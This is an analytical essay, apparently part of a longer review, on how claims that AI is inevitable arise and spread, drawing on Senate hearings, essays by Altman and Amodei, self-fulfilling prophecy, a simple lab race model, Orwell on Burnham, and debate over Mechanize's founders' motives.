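People who believe that AI is inevitable may still dislike it but stop considering alternatives. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this in six hearings held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the statements by theme and found that inevitability was one of three recurring ideas. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

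Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, told the experts who wanted a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. He plainly didn't approve of the gold rush, but Leach argues that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to rule out laws that would slow AI down.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the hearings aren't enough to establish it. Blumenthal may have based his prediction on a count of likely Senate votes. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter, so the senators had certainly heard of the alternative. Still, it is odd for a senator to talk about a pause as something he could only predict, when he was one of a hundred people who could vote for one.

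Leach also notices that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation would hold it back, which seems contradictory. The witnesses could reply that AI is inevitable somewhere in the world, while America's lead is fragile. That position is consistent, but it means that American laws affect who builds AI and when, so it gives senators no reason to think their choices don't matter.

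Company leaders make similar claims to the public. In an essay that Fisher and Severini quote, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". As with the last lines of Mechanize's essay, a hurried reader may not distinguish between the two claims.

Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that Altman's later essay *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* both make artificial general intelligence look like the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of disputed research and enormous spending as "deep learning worked." Amodei similarly describes democracy as the place where humanity was already headed.

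Barkett is right that Altman's "Deep learning worked" leaves out everyone who decided to pay for it. But Barkett's reading of Amodei is harder to test. Amodei says in the same essay that the triumph of democracy isn't guaranteed, and Barkett treats such admissions as part of what makes the optimism persuasive. If confident and doubtful passages both support the theory, it is unclear what Amodei could have written that would count against it. Barkett proposes checking whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it, and thinks Amodei's opening cautions do not. A reader could conclude that the later warnings about democracy do, since Amodei goes on to say that people will have to fight for it. Barkett also acknowledges that a study of two essays can't show whether readers believed them.

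### Forecasts that help themselves come true

If enough senators think an AI pause won't happen, it won't. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this kind of belief. His example was a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

Jodi Dean, in *The inevitability fetish*, argues that AI works in much the same way. Put as a series of steps, the process looks like this:

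1. Technology companies tell investors that powerful AI is inevitable.
2. Investors who believe them would rather own part of it than miss out, so they provide billions of dollars.
3. The companies spend the money on chips, data and electricity, and their AI improves.
4. Rival companies and governments conclude that somebody will build powerful AI, so they try to get there first.
5. The faster progress makes the original claim more convincing, and more money arrives.

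Dean argues that without the talk of inevitability, the companies couldn't raise the money, and powerful AI would become less inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes earlier research that found something similar among governments. China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable in their national strategies. The researchers argued that this makes it hard for governments to change course, because they then need returns on what they have spent and have promises to keep.

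Dean is right that belief matters, but belief alone can't make a technology succeed. Investors' confidence would not have produced a perpetual motion machine. Dean's list of technologies that came and went includes the Concorde, which two governments backed. A reader replied to Dean that capable AI models are already free to download, and that a single person built OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in early 2026. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI would disappear if investors lost faith. But OpenClaw runs on models that other people spent a great deal of money to train, so it is weaker evidence about whether the next generation of models is inevitable.

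Whether belief can start a race also depends on what each laboratory wants. Suppose a laboratory values the possible results as follows:

- Everyone waits: 10
- It races while the others wait: 8
- Everyone races: 4
- It waits while the others race: 0

If the laboratory thinks the others will wait with probability *p*, then waiting is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If every laboratory thinks this way, a widely believed forecast that the chance of restraint is only 50 percent will make all of them race. The forecasters will then say they were right to be doubtful, even though every laboratory would have waited if they had all put the chance at 80 percent.

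Suppose instead that racing while the others wait is worth 12. Racing is then worth 4 + 8*p*, which is more than the 10*p* from waiting, whatever *p* is. The laboratory therefore races no matter what it believes about the others, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. Stopping it would take an enforceable agreement or something else that changes the values, because changing the forecast won't work.

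A self-fulfilling forecast can be accurate, and sensible people may have to plan around it, but it doesn't show that the outcome is strictly inevitable. Dean separates three claims that people tend to combine when they call AI inevitable: you can't stop it, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build it as fast as you can. In the first version of the example, even "you can't stop it" is true only for a laboratory acting alone.

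### Admiring the winner

Approving of an outcome can also lead people to predict it. In 1946 George Orwell published an essay on James Burnham, an American writer who had predicted that a new class of managers would replace the capitalists and rule the world. While Germany was winning the Second World War, Burnham wrote a book in which he expected a German victory and the breakup of the Soviet Union. By 1944, with the Soviet army advancing, he was writing about Stalin's greatness and expecting the Soviet Union to dominate Europe and Asia.

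Orwell pointed out that each time, Burnham had predicted more of whatever was already happening. He put this down to power worship. "Whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible", he wrote. On this account, Burnham thought the Germans and then the Soviets were certain to win because he was impressed by their strength, rather than coming to admire them because he had calculated that they would win.

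Surveys alone can't distinguish Orwell's explanation from anticipatory rationalization. Kay and colleagues cite older studies in which people's ratings of how likely and how desirable something was correlated at between 0.40 and 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. One of these studies was about the 1980 election between Ronald Reagan and Jimmy Carter. Reagan's supporters may have expected him to win because they liked him, or liked him more because they expected him to win. Kay and colleagues made up the forecasts in their own study so that they could tell whether the expectation or the liking came first.

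Someone who admires the leading AI companies may similarly find it easy to believe that nothing can stop them. One test is whether a forecaster's predictions change whenever a different company or country takes the lead, as Burnham's did.

But events, not Orwell's diagnosis, showed that Burnham was wrong. Germany lost the war, and the Soviet Union had not broken up. Orwell also thought Burnham's general theory about managers was quite plausible, whatever had attracted Burnham to it.

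### Motives and arguments

The same caution applies to Mechanize's founders, who sell the automation they call inevitable. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in an online discussion of their essay that they were rationalizing. He argued that people who have staked their careers, money and status on making human labor worthless will try hard not to see that there is a choice. Another reader thought the founders did not really believe that full automation was good, because if they did, they would have spent most of the essay arguing for it.

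Someone else replied that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company, so the company couldn't be the reason for them. Kulveit then cited a comment that Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, had written about two years before the essay. In it, Barnett described humans gradually handing control to AIs whose values later drift, called this outcome "very bad", and suggested that people might use AI to foresee and prevent it. Barnett answered that his views had changed, but less than Kulveit thought. He objects to AIs taking power by force, but thinks a peaceful, lawful transfer would probably be good or at least neutral.

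The order of events matters to Kulveit's suggestion. If the founders already believed that full automation was coming and would be good, they may have started the company because of those beliefs. But running the company could still bias them later, since it gives them less reason to look for mistakes in their beliefs. An outsider can't tell from a few comments whether the founders are rationalizing. The experiments can't settle it either, because they measure average differences between groups and don't identify which people were rationalizing.

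Even if Kulveit is right about the founders' motives, their essay could still be correct. The argument that a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms would be no better or worse if someone with no investments had made it. Motives matter more when readers have to take someone's word. If Mechanize reported that its private tests showed full automation to be three years away, its financial interest would be a good reason to ask for the data. Critics of AI also have careers and reputations that depend on their being right, so anyone who dismisses Mechanize's arguments because of who made them would have to dismiss many of the replies too.

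People are better placed to check their own opinions. The woman who now minds full automation less could imagine learning that it is impossible after all. If she would be disappointed because it might have cured diseases, she has a reason for her new opinion that she can examine. If she would mostly be relieved, she probably hasn't changed her mind about whether full automation would be good.
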